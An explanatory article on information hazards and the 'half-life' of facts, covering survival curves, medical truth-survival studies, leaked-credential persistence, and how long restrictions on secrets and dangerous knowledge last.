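# Information half-life and time-limited restrictions on hazardous knowledge

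## What makes information hazardous, stale or restricted

Some true information helps people do harm, and those who hold it often try to stop it from spreading. Governments classify weapon designs, software companies keep quiet about flaws until they have fixed them, biologists sometimes leave a gene sequence out of a paper, and AI developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from their models. Because secrecy also slows research and hides mistakes, it matters how long the danger lasts, and this varies greatly from one piece of information to another.

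A password leaked onto a public website stops being dangerous once its owner changes it, and hiding the page after that protects nobody. The principle of the fission bomb is that a chain reaction in enough uranium or plutonium releases energy fast enough to destroy a city. That is as true today as it was in 1945, and nobody can change it. Physics students learn it as a matter of course, but it is still not harmless, since a government that wants a bomb starts from it. Most restricted information lies somewhere between these two cases, and the practical problem is to tell which of its dangers will expire and when.

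### Information hazards

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". False information falls outside the definition, even if it does great damage. A writer for Convergence Analysis, a research group, adds two clarifications. First, the definition requires only a risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Second, the harm need not fall on the person who learns the information, although people often use the term as if it did.

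Three categories in Bostrom's long catalogue of information hazards matter for knowledge that ages. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable developer can work them out. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, and he adds that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to try it. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public, because this shortens an adversary's search through the countless ways of doing harm.

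Drawing attention to a threat can be hazardous even without technical details, and this is called an attention hazard. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they thought such weapons useful and began to develop its own. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme. Researchers now sometimes apply the term to their own work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that language models let people with little training in biology perform at or above expert level. The researchers called this finding an attention hazard but published it anyway, arguing that concealing it would deprive the people who build safeguards of an early warning.

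Data, ideas and attention age differently. A particular sequence or blueprint may lose its importance when a better one replaces it. The idea of a fission bomb cannot go stale, because it is a fact about nature. Attention fades if people leave a subject alone, but trying to suppress the subject can revive it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers that an idea is being concealed may conclude that it is valuable. He also notes that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

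### Validity, exclusivity and usability

The phrase "going out of date" conflates three properties of information that can change independently. *Validity* is whether the information still holds in the present situation where someone would use it. Information that still holds is current, and information that once held but no longer does is stale. *Exclusivity* is whether the people who would misuse the information still lack it. *Usability* is whether someone who has the information could do harm with it, given their skills and equipment and the defences they would meet.

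Information can lose its validity while remaining unknown to outsiders and useful to them. Arvin Quist's handbook *Security Classification of Information*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how US officials classify the time and route of a nuclear material shipment until it arrives. After that, the information is stale because nobody can use it to ambush the shipment. But outsiders may still not know the route, and it may still be useful to them because past routes can reveal the pattern of future ones. Quist makes an exception to declassification for that case.

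Leaked credentials can lose their exclusivity while they still work. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and access keys, searches public computer code for them and tests whether they work. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that over 64% of the credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Anybody could have copied them in the meantime. The example that opened this section, a password whose owner changed it, seems to be less common.

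Lewis and colleagues recount that in 2013 researchers described what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin against it existed. An effective antitoxin would greatly reduce the sequence's usability for a poisoner without changing its accuracy or secrecy.

Information can also become more usable. Lewis and colleagues warn that it grows more hazardous if it depends on a biological technique that is about to become much cheaper. Usability also depends on who has the information. They observe that only large state-like actors can build nuclear weapons, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a banking program.

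Information becomes less dangerous when it loses validity or usability, but more dangerous when it loses exclusivity, and a restriction then does less good. A leaked credential that still works is most dangerous just when secrecy has stopped helping, so GitGuardian advises that taking it down does not make its owner safe and only revoking it does. In the US, Executive Order 13526 of 2009, reproduced on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, provides that a leak does not automatically declassify information. Attention hazards are one good reason for this rule, since a leak may have reached few people, and an official release would show everyone else which rumour to believe.

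Exclusivity is a matter of degree and depends on whom one is worried about. When a laboratory assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercial DNA, specialists learned little because others had already built far larger genomes. But the news coverage spelled out the implications for everybody else, so Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, still treats the episode as a hazard. Lewis and colleagues conclude from such cases that an easily discovered fact can circulate if the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, because they probably have it already. If the likely misusers are many and unskilled, most of them might never make even an easy discovery alone.

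### Half-life, expiry rate and survival curve

Three terms describe how fast a collection of facts, secrets or flaws expires. Its *half-life* is the time it takes for half of the items to expire. Its *expiry rate* is the chance, per unit of time, that an item that has not yet expired will do so. Its *survival curve* shows the share of items that have not expired by each age.

The word half-life comes from radioactive decay, where the decay rate is constant, so an old atom is as likely to decay in the next hour as a new one. At a constant rate of 10% a year, 90% of a set would remain after one year, 81% after two, and half after about six and a half. Information seldom expires at a constant rate. The figures below, from GitGuardian, show the share of leaked credentials that still work, by year. The ages are approximate, and the last column is calculated from the one before it.

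| Year of leak | Age when tested | Still valid | Lost since the row above, as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | under 1 year | 77% | 23% |
| 2024 | 1–2 years | 70% | 9% |
| 2023 | 2–3 years | 66% | 6% |
| 2022 | 3–4 years | 64% | 3% |

The third column, read downwards, is a rough survival curve, and the fourth is a rough expiry rate, which drops as the credentials age. A plausible explanation is that careful owners replace a leaked key quickly and the rest never do. If the first year's loss of 23% were a constant annual rate, about 35% of the keys would still work after four years. The true figure is nearly twice that, and the half-life is longer than the period the table covers.

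Each row covers a different batch of credentials, though, so the rows may differ for reasons other than age. GitGuardian also retested the 2022 batch, and the share still valid fell from nearly 70% in January 2025 to just over 64% a year later. About 8% of the credentials that were still valid became invalid in that year, compared with 3% in the table's last row, so the rate of loss probably slows less than the table suggests.

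A half-life also depends on what goes into the set. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) tracked how long different parts of Wikipedia articles last before an editor replaces them. The opening sentence had a median life of 46 days and the body text 93. The fields of the summary box, which hold things like chemical formulas, lasted 3,740 days, or about ten years, and the category labels hardly ever changed. One half-life for all of Wikipedia would describe none of these. (Editors also rewrite sentences that were perfectly true, so the figures measure revision more than falsehood.)

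### Forms of restriction and how they end

Secrecy keeps information inside a closed group, and sometimes hides the fact that it exists. An embargo withholds it for a time. Controlled access limits it to vetted people, and redaction publishes a document without its dangerous parts. The newest form of restriction is removal from an AI model. Developers can filter documents out of the training data so that the model never learns their content, or alter a trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge, which they call unlearning. Both methods take away the model's help in finding and applying the information, but leave the books and websites it came from unchanged.

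These forms can be used together. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, orders several of them for research results, from full publication through redaction and controlled access to delayed release, in which researchers announce at once that they are withholding something and why. *AllotNet*, a study of moral judgement in the allocation of humanitarian aid, combines two. Its full materials are under embargo until 1 August 2030 so that future participants cannot learn the scoring key, and until then the public version (2026) refers to its seven criteria only as A1 to A7.

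That embargo is a *fixed-date restriction*. So is the default in the White House order, which requires officials who cannot name an earlier date or event to mark a document for release after 10 years, or after up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. The date may be based on an estimate of how long the danger will last. When the US Department of Energy discovers that it has sent out a classified document without the proper marking, it sends the recipients a notice that is itself classified, usually for two years. Officials assume that by then somebody will have marked or destroyed every copy.

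An *event-triggered restriction* ends when a specified event occurs, such as the arrival of a shipment or the deployment of a weapon that an adversary can then observe for itself. This matches the period of danger more closely than a fixed end date can. But somebody has to notice the event, and it may never happen.

A *renewable restriction* lapses unless someone extends it. The model is the American secrecy order on patents. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the patent commissioner may keep an invention secret for at most one year. To renew the order for another year, the agency that requested it must affirm that the national interest still requires secrecy. The yearly limit doesn't apply in wartime or declared national emergencies, when orders last until some months after the war or emergency ends. Under the US order that preceded the present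 classification system, an official could instead mark a document "Originating Agency's Determination Required", which set no end date and left outsiders waiting for the agency to act. Navaie would rule that out for AI research by requiring every restriction to have a date or condition for re-evaluation, and by letting outsiders contest any restriction that continues past it.

### Should restrictions expire or last?

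Many people think restrictions should expire because secrets become less harmful over time. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years, and that it was more reasonable to expect others to have it within as little as one. Peter Swire argued at Just Security in 2015 that the half-life of secrets was getting shorter. Many military secrets also become worthless without any leak, as the plan of an attack does once the attack is over. People who guard secrets also have motives for guarding them too long. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to classified information is many insiders' main source of power.

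The opposing argument is that restrictions should last because nobody can recall published knowledge. Esvelt writes that it takes only one well-meaning scientist to "irretrievably release" a technological hazard. US law partly reflects this difficulty, since officials may reclassify a properly released document only if, among other conditions, they can recover it without drawing undue attention to it. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) traces the disagreement back to the physicists of the atomic bomb. Edward Teller held that there is "no case where ignorance should be preferred to knowledge". The paper sides with Robert Oppenheimer, who wanted to limit the spread of nuclear information as far as possible, even though what was already known could not be taken back.

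The second view rests on a real asymmetry. An official can still release a harmless fact after keeping it secret for a year too long, but cannot take back a dangerous fact released a year too early. The lost year cannot be recovered either, and if other scientists needed the fact to build a defence, people may die because of the delay.

Each side also chooses cases that suit it. Supporters of expiry cite attack plans, where it seems obviously right, and opponents cite bomb physics, where it seems reckless. The FAS handbook records direct disagreement even about how long secrets can be kept. The journalist Hanson Baldwin wrote in 1946 that no military secret can be kept for long. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, replied two years later that this "flies in the face of the facts", and cited the detection of submarines by sound pulses, which had stayed secret long enough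 to matter in the Second World War. John Foster, a former head of research at the US Defense Department, told the Senate in 1974 that there could be no "magic formula" for how many years a secret would stay sensitive, because advances in technology, the luck of either side's spies, and political and military events could all change the answer.

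## How to tell whether a fact is still current

Suppose a thief finds a note that reads "on 3 May the code was 4417". If the note was accurate when somebody wrote it, it will stay accurate even if the code changes, because it only describes the code on 3 May. But the thief wants to know whether 4417 will open the door tonight. To conclude that from the note, the thief has to assume that nobody has changed the code since, and this assumption becomes less likely to be true every week.

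A recorded fact is stale when it no longer supports the conclusion someone wants to draw about the present, so the same note can be stale for one purpose and useful for another. Ten expired codes will not open a door, but if all ten are birthdays in the owner's family, they can help someone guess the eleventh. Similarly, US officials sometimes keep the route of a nuclear shipment secret after it has arrived, because past routes can help someone predict later ones. An undated note such as "the code is 4417" obscures the difference between what was true when it was written and what is true now, because its meaning depends on the day someone reads it.

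### Facts persist by default

People usually assume, without noticing, that things have stayed as they were. A driver who parked this morning walks back to the same spot in the evening. Artificial intelligence researchers had to make this assumption explicit when they wrote programs that plan sequences of actions. A program that plans to switch on a lamp must also conclude that the table will still be there afterwards, and nobody can list everything that an action leaves unchanged. Researchers call this the frame problem, and *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (McDermott, 1982) treated it as a question about the persistence of facts. Most planning programs of the period assumed by default that once a statement becomes true, it stays true until something makes it false.

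Philosophers call this kind of default reasoning defeasible because further information can overturn its conclusions. Pollock's *Perceptual Reasoning* proposes rules of this sort for an agent, artificial or otherwise, that has to update what it has perceived as the world changes. Direct observation can defeat the default, as when the thief tries the code and the door stays shut. News of an event that would have made the fact out of date can also defeat it, such as learning that the tenants moved out last week and that the landlord always resets the lock.

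Often a fact has almost certainly lapsed, but neither kind of evidence is available. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, give the example of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can easily predict that the newspaper will be gone by the next ride on that train, but will find it nearly impossible to predict who will remove it or when. A program that removes a stored fact only when it can infer a contrary event would list the newspaper as on the train forever. The abstract of their companion paper, *A model for reasoning about persistence and causation*, describes the same problem in general terms.

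Defaults can also conflict. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested formal logics on a short story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person. By default the gun stays loaded and the person stays alive, but one of these defaults must fail. Anyone who hears the story concludes that the person dies. The logics could not rule out that the gun had somehow become unloaded during the wait, since that also violates only one default. A program needs information about how likely each kind of fact is to stop being true, and a simple rule that facts persist does not provide it.

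### The probability that an old fact still holds

Dean and Kanazawa replaced the single default with a separate rule for each kind of fact. Each rule contains a *survivor function*, which gives the probability that a fact known to hold at one time still holds after a given interval. This is the previous section's survival curve applied to one item instead of a whole set. They considered a factory where a robot foreman chooses which truck to load next and must account for drivers who get tired of waiting and leave. In one example, the probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes, reaching about 81% after an hour and 50% after roughly three hours and twenty minutes.

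The simplest survivor function assumes a constant expiry rate, written λ (lambda). In each short stretch of time the same fraction of the surviving facts expires, and the share left after time t is

S(t) = exp(−λt).

Setting S(t) to one half and solving for t gives the half-life:

half-life = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ.

For the truck, a loss of 5% per quarter-hour means λ is about 0.051 per quarter-hour, so the half-life is about 13.5 quarter-hours.

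Often nobody knows exactly when the fact was last true. A client says a truck will arrive around noon, or a thief buys a list of passwords that somebody collected at some time last year. Dean and Kanazawa handle this by averaging. They take every moment z at which the fact might have become true, weight it by the probability density f(z) of that moment, and multiply by the chance of surviving from then until now:

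π(t) = ∫ f(z) exp(−λ(t − z)) dz, taken over all z up to t.

If passwords have a half-life of one year and a thief's list is equally likely to date from any time in the past twelve months, an expected 72% of its passwords still work. For a list known to be a year old, the figure is 50%.

The same averaging shows how often someone has to recheck a collection of facts to keep it current. Suppose an editor checks each item every I years and corrects any that have lapsed. At a randomly chosen moment, the time since an item's last check is equally likely to be anything from zero to I, so the average share of current items is

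(1 − exp(−λI)) / (λI).

For a half-life of 5.5 years, which is about right for the medical reviews described below, λ is 0.126 per year. With a check every two years, λI is 0.252, and the average is 0.223 / 0.252, or about 88%. Other intervals give the following results.

| Time between checks | Current just before a check | Current on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 88% | 94% |
| 2 years | 78% | 88% |
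| 5 years | 53% | 74% |
| 10 years | 28% | 57% |

When checks are frequent, the share of stale items is close to λI/2, so an editor who wants to halve it has to check about twice as often. To keep 95% of the items current, the editor would have to check the whole collection every ten months. The same formula applies to a criminal who periodically tests a stock of stolen passwords and replaces the dead ones. If nobody retrains a language model, the facts in it are never rechecked and have been ageing at least since its knowledge cutoff.

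Some events that will make a fact out of date are foreseeable, such as the closing of the factory, after which no truck will be at the dock however long the drivers are willing to wait. Dean and Kanazawa say such an event *clips* the fact, and they multiply the survival probability by the chance that the event has not happened yet. They admit that this tends to count the same effect twice. If an office resets every door code on 1 January, and someone estimates λ from records that include those resets, then adding the reset as a separate event makes old codes seem more likely to be out of date than they are.

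The constant rate is a strong assumption. It implies that a fact's chance of still being current depends only on the time since someone last checked it, not on how old it was then. If the rate changes with age, a fact confirmed after it had lasted *a* years has a probability of S(*a* + *t*) / S(*a*) of lasting another *t* years, which can be much higher or lower than S(*t*). For example, the expiry rate of leaked credentials falls with age, so credentials that have already worked for three years are more likely to keep working than new ones.

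### How knowledge acquired a half-life

The use of "half-life" to describe knowledge came from library research. In *The "half-life" of some scientific and technical literatures*, Burton and Kebler (1960), a librarian and a physicist, compared radioactive decay with the rate at which scientific literature goes out of use, hoping to help libraries plan their collections. Later authors credited them with inventing the idea, but Száva-Kováts (2002), in *Unfounded attribution of the "half-life" index-number of literature obsolescence*, showed that they had neither coined the term nor much liked it. Their article granted the analogy only "some validity" and argued that the two kinds of half-life were essentially different. In 1961 Burton proposed calling the measure "median age" instead, but few people adopted the term.

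Unlike a decayed atom, an old article still exists after people stop using it. *The 'half-life' of periodical literature* (Line, 1970) explains that the half-life of a literature is commonly the period in which half of the literature now in active use was published. If half the articles that chemists cite this year are less than eight years old, the half-life of the chemistry literature is eight years. Line and Sandison (1974), in *Progress in Documentation*, describe a different measure with the same name, the time in which an item receives half of all the uses it will ever receive. They complain that hardly any writers on obsolescence had defined the term.

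These half-lives can shrink even if nothing goes out of date. If the total number of papers in a field doubles every ten years, half of them are less than ten years old. Researchers who chose their references at random would then produce a half-life of ten years. Line also cited Bourne's earlier warning that different studies had produced widely different results. Line concluded that many of the published half-lives were not valid beyond the sample they came from.

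Writers often attribute the broader phrase "half-life of knowledge" to the economist Fritz Machlup. His *Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the US* (1962) is largely an accounting of American spending on knowledge, from schooling to telephone calls, which it put at $136 billion in 1958. The book separates knowledge of enduring interest from knowledge of transitory interest, but that is again a distinction about what people want to know. The idea that knowledge has a half-life was already popular by 1963, when Time magazine reported an estimate that half of what new engineering graduates knew would be obsolete by 1973.

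Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, combined these ideas in a 2012 book for general readers, which The Marginalian's *The Half-Life of Facts* quotes at length. Nobody can predict when a single atom of uranium will decay, but half of a large lump will decay in 704 million years. Arbesman argues that facts are just as predictable in bulk, so we can measure how long it takes for half of a subject's knowledge to be overturned. He also classifies facts by how quickly they change. Stock prices change by the minute, while the number of continents hardly changes at all. What he calls mesofacts, such as the world's population, fall in between and change within a lifetime.

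Comparing facts to uranium overstates the similarity. A lump of uranium decays smoothly because every atom of the same isotope has the same chance of decaying and no atom affects its neighbours. Facts differ in how likely they are to expire, and many expire together. A company that resets all its passwords after a break-in makes thousands of facts out of date in an afternoon, and a large clinical trial can do the same to parts of several textbooks at once. Even when facts expire independently, having many of them makes the survival curve smooth but not necessarily exponential.

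A half-life calculated from citations also measures how often a work is used, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. Tatsioni (2007) tracked citations to two 1993 articles which reported that people who took vitamin E had about 40% less cardiovascular disease. Many randomized trials later failed to find the benefit, yet by the end of 2006 the articles had collected 1,395 and 1,234 citations. Physicists, by contrast, seldom cite the discovery of fission, though nobody doubts it. Griffith, Servi and colleagues (1979), in *The Aging of Scientific Literature*, found that even a single journal may age at very different speeds for different groups of users. This is a serious defect for hazardous information, because a document that nobody has opened for thirty years looks obsolete by every measure of use but is as accurate as it was before.

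### Lifetimes that have not ended

Somebody has to check facts directly to find out whether they still hold, and the checking nearly always stops before all of them have expired. Dean and Kanazawa describe the easy case, in which a program has tracked every instance of some fact from beginning to end. With n completed lifetimes, the survival curve starts at 100%, drops by 1/n at the end of each lifetime, and reaches zero at the end of the longest.

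This method is unreliable when some lifetimes are unfinished. Suppose someone tracks six passwords. Three stop working after one, three and five years. The other three still worked when last tested, at two, four and six years. Statisticians call these lifetimes *censored*, meaning that the password lasted at least that long but nobody knows how much longer. Leaving them out gives a median life of three years, which is too short because long-lived passwords are the most likely to be censored. Treating them as expired on the day of the last test gives three and a half years, which is also too short.

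The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each password for as long as it was observed. Six passwords are under observation when the first one fails after one year, so the survival curve drops to 5/6, or 83%. By the second failure, at three years, one password has failed and another has left the sample. Four remain under observation, so the curve drops by a quarter, to 62.5%. Only two remain at the next failure, at five years, so the curve drops by half, to 31%. The estimated median life is five years because that is when the curve first falls below 50%.

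The method assumes that items which leave the sample were as likely to go out of date as those that stay. This can easily be false. If a tester loses track of a password because its owner took the website down, the owner was probably also about to change the password, so the method will overestimate how long passwords last.

### Two measurements from medicine

Medicine has the best data, because doctors need to know whether old findings still hold. Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, took the conclusion that best summarized each of 474 articles about cirrhosis and hepatitis in adults. The articles were published between 1945 and 1999, mostly in two leading journals, the *Lancet* and *Gastroenterology*. Six liver specialists classified each conclusion as still true, obsolete but not false, or false, without knowing when, where or by whom it had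 been published. At least three had to agree, and an even split between true and not true counted as true. In 2000 they judged 285 conclusions (60%) to be still true, and the estimated half-life was 45 years.

The figure became famous at once. In *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, an editorial for his own medical journal, Clough (2002) told doctors it was now official that half of what they had learned in medical school would be false or obsolete by the time they retired. The editorial also reports that 26% of conclusions survived for 50 years. A constant expiry rate with a half-life of 45 years would have given 46%.

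Part of the gap probably comes from how the first study dated failures. If the panel judged a conclusion from 1950 to be false in 2000, the study counted it as having lasted fifty years, even if doctors had rejected it in 1960. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010), in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, accepted this criticism, estimated the year in which each failed conclusion had actually failed, and asked a partly new panel to update the verdicts. The panel judged 284 conclusions true, 90 obsolete and 100 false. The half-life was still 45 years, with 85% surviving at 20 years and 52% at 40.

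This curve isn't exponential either, but here the failure rate rises over time, whereas the rate for leaked credentials falls. The reported figures imply that about 0.8% of the surviving conclusions failed each year in the first two decades and about 2.5% a year in the next two. A new conclusion had an 85% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 73% if the rate had been constant, while one that had already lasted 20 years had only a 61% chance of lasting another 20. Age may not be the cause, though, because only articles published before 1970 provide evidence of what happens after 40 years, and their methods were much weaker on average than those of later articles.

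The update also allows a more direct test, which contradicts the 45-year half-life. With that half-life, about 37 of the 285 conclusions that were true in 2000 should have been overturned by 2009. Only three were, and two others that the first panel had rejected were now judged true. The panel was revising earlier verdicts and changed one only if at least three of its five members agreed, so it may have been slow to change its mind. But caution alone does not easily explain so large a gap.

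After 50 years, 72% of negative conclusions, such as that a treatment does not work, still held, compared with 40% of positive ones. *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong*, in The Rheumatologist, reports that Hall and Platell estimated in 1997 that conclusions in surgery also have a half-life of 45 years, based on abstracts published between 1935 and 1994. They put the loss of truth at 0.75% a year, which does not obviously fit that half-life. A constant rate of 0.75% implies a half-life of 92 years. A straight-line loss of 0.75 percentage points a year would reach one half after 45 years only if about a sixth of the conclusions had been untrue from the start.

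A systematic review gathers all the trials of a treatment and combines their results. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) checked 100 such reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published from 1995 to 2005, for later evidence that would call for an update. A review counted as out of date if new trials changed the statistical significance of a main result or of any result on deaths, or changed the size of the effect by at least half. It also counted as out of date if later work described the treatment's effectiveness very differently, reported a new harm, or added a caveat that would alter a doctor's decision.

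Such a signal appeared for 57 of the reviews, and the other 43 had shown none by the end of follow-up. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years after publication (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6 years). Reviews of cardiovascular treatments went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others. Reviews whose original trials had conflicting results went out of date at about twice the rate of those whose trials had consistent results.

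The exponential curve fits fairly well here. With a half-life of 5.5 years, 12% of reviews should expire within one year and 22% within two, and the reported figures were 15% and 23%. With only 100 reviews, chance alone could account for the three-point gap. But 7% had expired before publication, because new trials had appeared during writing and editing. The other reviews expired at a close to constant rate, about 9% a year in each of the first two years and an average of just under 12% a year from then until the 5.5-year median.

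If we instead count from the day the reviewers finished searching for trials, only 4% of reviews expired within one year and 11% within two. Even a constant rate with a half-life of seven years would have produced 9% and 18%. The slow start makes sense, because a review is nearly complete on the day of the search and new trials take time to run and publish. *Survival analysis*, an online guide, advises starting the clock when an item first becomes at risk of expiring, which for a fact is the moment of observation. A file of passwords that appears online in December may contain passwords copied in January, so a buyer who counts from December could overestimate how many still work.

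Many medical reviews go unchecked for longer than 5.5 years, the half-life that Shojania and colleagues measured. In August 2020 the Cochrane database, the best-known collection of systematic reviews, held 7,931 reviews with a median age of 5.3 years, according to *Most Cochrane reviews have not been updated for more than 5 years*. If the same half-life applies to these reviews, a review of median age has only about an even chance of being current.

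Both studies are about medicine, but one half-life is eight times the other, mostly because the studies define expiry differently. Poynard's panel asked whether a sentence was still true, while Shojania and colleagues asked whether anything had happened that a careful doctor would want to know.

It's also doubtful that either study measured staleness in the sense that matters to the thief. The code was 4417 until someone changed it. Cirrhosis did not change between 1960 and 2000, so most of the conclusions about it that the panel called false had been false all along, and only the evidence had changed. The conclusions that the panel called obsolete, which made up nearly half of the 190 that had failed by 2009, were not wrong. Doctors had found better treatments, but the old ones would still work as described. A superseded treatment is of little use to a doctor, but someone who wants to do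 harm can still use a superseded method because they don't need the best one.

### Why one half-life for a field misleads

Suppose half the facts in some field have a half-life of one year and the other half have a half-life of 20 years. After five years, about 3% of the short-lived facts and 84% of the long-lived ones are still current. Together these make up about 44% of the original facts, and 96% of them are long-lived. Half of all the facts have expired after about three and a quarter years, and someone who knew only this number might treat it as the half-life of the field. The last column of the table gives that person's predictions.

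| Age | Facts still current | Long-lived share of those | Predicted from a single half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 73% | 66% | 81% |
| 5 years | 44% | 96% | 34% |
| 10 years | 35% | over 99% | 12% |
| 20 years | 25% | nearly 100% | 1.4% |

The single half-life overestimates how many facts are still current in the first year and greatly underestimates it later. After 20 years, it implies that almost no facts are current, when a quarter are. An official who lifted a restriction on that basis would release about 18 times as many still-current secrets as expected.

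In this example, 27% of the facts expire in the first year, but only 5% of the survivors expire in the sixth, because the short-lived facts have already dropped out. No individual fact has become more durable. The expiry rate of leaked credentials may fall for the same reason, with careful owners replacing theirs early and careless owners leaving theirs in place. The overall curve is not enough to confirm this, because it would have the same shape if each key became less likely to be replaced as it aged, for example because more software came to depend on it.

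Dean and Kanazawa expected their robot foreman to run into this when predicting how long truck drivers would wait. If the recorded waiting times fall into clusters, they write, the rule probably covers several kinds of driver, and the foreman should start recording which kind each driver is. They add that a sudden bend in the curve usually points to an event that nobody has allowed for, such as an announcement that the factory closes in 15 minutes, which sends many drivers away at once, or an offer of free coffee and donuts, which keeps some of them waiting. The practical lesson is to sort facts by kind before measuring how long they last. The program in their paper could not sort them afterwards because storing every detail about every truck would have taken too many resources.

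### What this can settle about hazardous facts

Hardly anyone has published survival data on hazardous information. To draw a survival curve, a researcher needs a list of items compiled at the start and a way to learn when each one expires, and secrecy usually prevents both. The main exceptions are leaked credentials, which a machine can test by the million, and software flaws, whose discovery and repair dates are public.

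It is hard to estimate how quickly facts expire from a small sample. Suppose a security officer follows 30 secret facts for a year and none expires. If the expiry rate is constant, this result is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with any rate from zero to about 10% a year, so the half-life could be as short as about seven years, or the facts could last forever. To rule out a half-life shorter than 45 years at the same level, the officer would have to follow nearly 200 facts for a year without seeing one expire.

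Rates measured on one group may not apply to another, even when the facts are of the same kind. The owner of a password may well change it after learning that it has leaked, whereas truck drivers don't quit because someone has estimated how long they stay in a job. Credentials found on public websites may therefore expire faster than those stolen quietly and never posted, but researchers can study only the public ones.

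A set of facts can also be dangerous when only a small share of it is still current. After seven half-lives, fewer than 1% of a set of passwords still work, so an intruder who needs one particular password has almost no chance. But if any password would get the intruder into a company, a list of 500 gives a 98% chance that at least one still works, provided they expire independently of one another.

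Facts about nature, such as the genetic sequence of a virus, do not expire, so the method has nothing to measure. If such a fact becomes less dangerous, it must have become harder to use, and a survival curve for its truth will remain at 100%.

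## How long state secrets last

Governments have put end dates on their secrets for decades, but nobody has published a survival curve for them. Outsiders cannot count the secrets governments still keep, and the officials who could count them have not done so publicly. The available evidence comes from secrets that got out and from the United States, which releases records on a schedule and reports its progress each year.

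### How a secret gets out

People who know a secret may leak it, on purpose or by accident. Contractors for US intelligence agencies have listed the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn while job hunting, according to Just Security. Spies and hackers steal secrets, as in the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed the records of 22 million government employees and family members. Outsiders can also work out secrets from public traces. Amateur astronomers around the world pool their sightings of spy satellites, and people discovered the CIA's secret flights of terrorism suspects in a similar way.

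A secret can also end when someone else does the same work. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and by 1968 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had tested their own. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret until 1997, but American academics had published the same ideas by 1977. Nobody knows how often this happens to state secrets, though researchers have measured how often different people find the same software flaw.

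It also matters who learns the secret. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb, but the public heard nothing about it until British police arrested him in 1950. For those five years, the design was still secret from almost everyone, but the Soviet government, which the secrecy was aimed at, already had it. A count of public disclosures would miss a case like this, as well as any theft that nobody has noticed yet.

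### Exposure as a matter of numbers and years

The best-known attempt to calculate how long a secret lasts came from a physicist who wanted to show that large conspiracies are implausible. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, supposed that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any given year, and that one leak is enough. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them leaks within a year is

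φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes treated φ as a constant expiry rate, so the chance that the secret is out after t years is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−φt).

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic evidence. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, which amounts to treating the time to exposure as the half-life.

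Suppose 1,000 people know a secret and the government wants to keep it for 25 years. With the PRISM estimate, p is 4.09 in a million, φ is 0.0041 per year, and φt is 0.102. The chance of exposure is then 1 − exp(−0.102), or about 10%. The last two columns repeat this calculation with each of the three estimates.

| Case | People | Years to exposure | p, per million per year | 1,000 people: exposed within 25 years | 1,000 people: half-life |
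|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 10% | 170 years |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 10% | 165 years |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 | over 99% | 3 years |

For groups of this size, φ is very nearly pN, so the chance of exposure depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years. With the lowest p, it reaches 5% after about 12,500 person-years, such as 502 people for 25 years or 125 people for a century. Whatever the value of p, halving the number of people who know a secret doubles the time it can be kept at the same risk, which is a good argument for telling fewer people.

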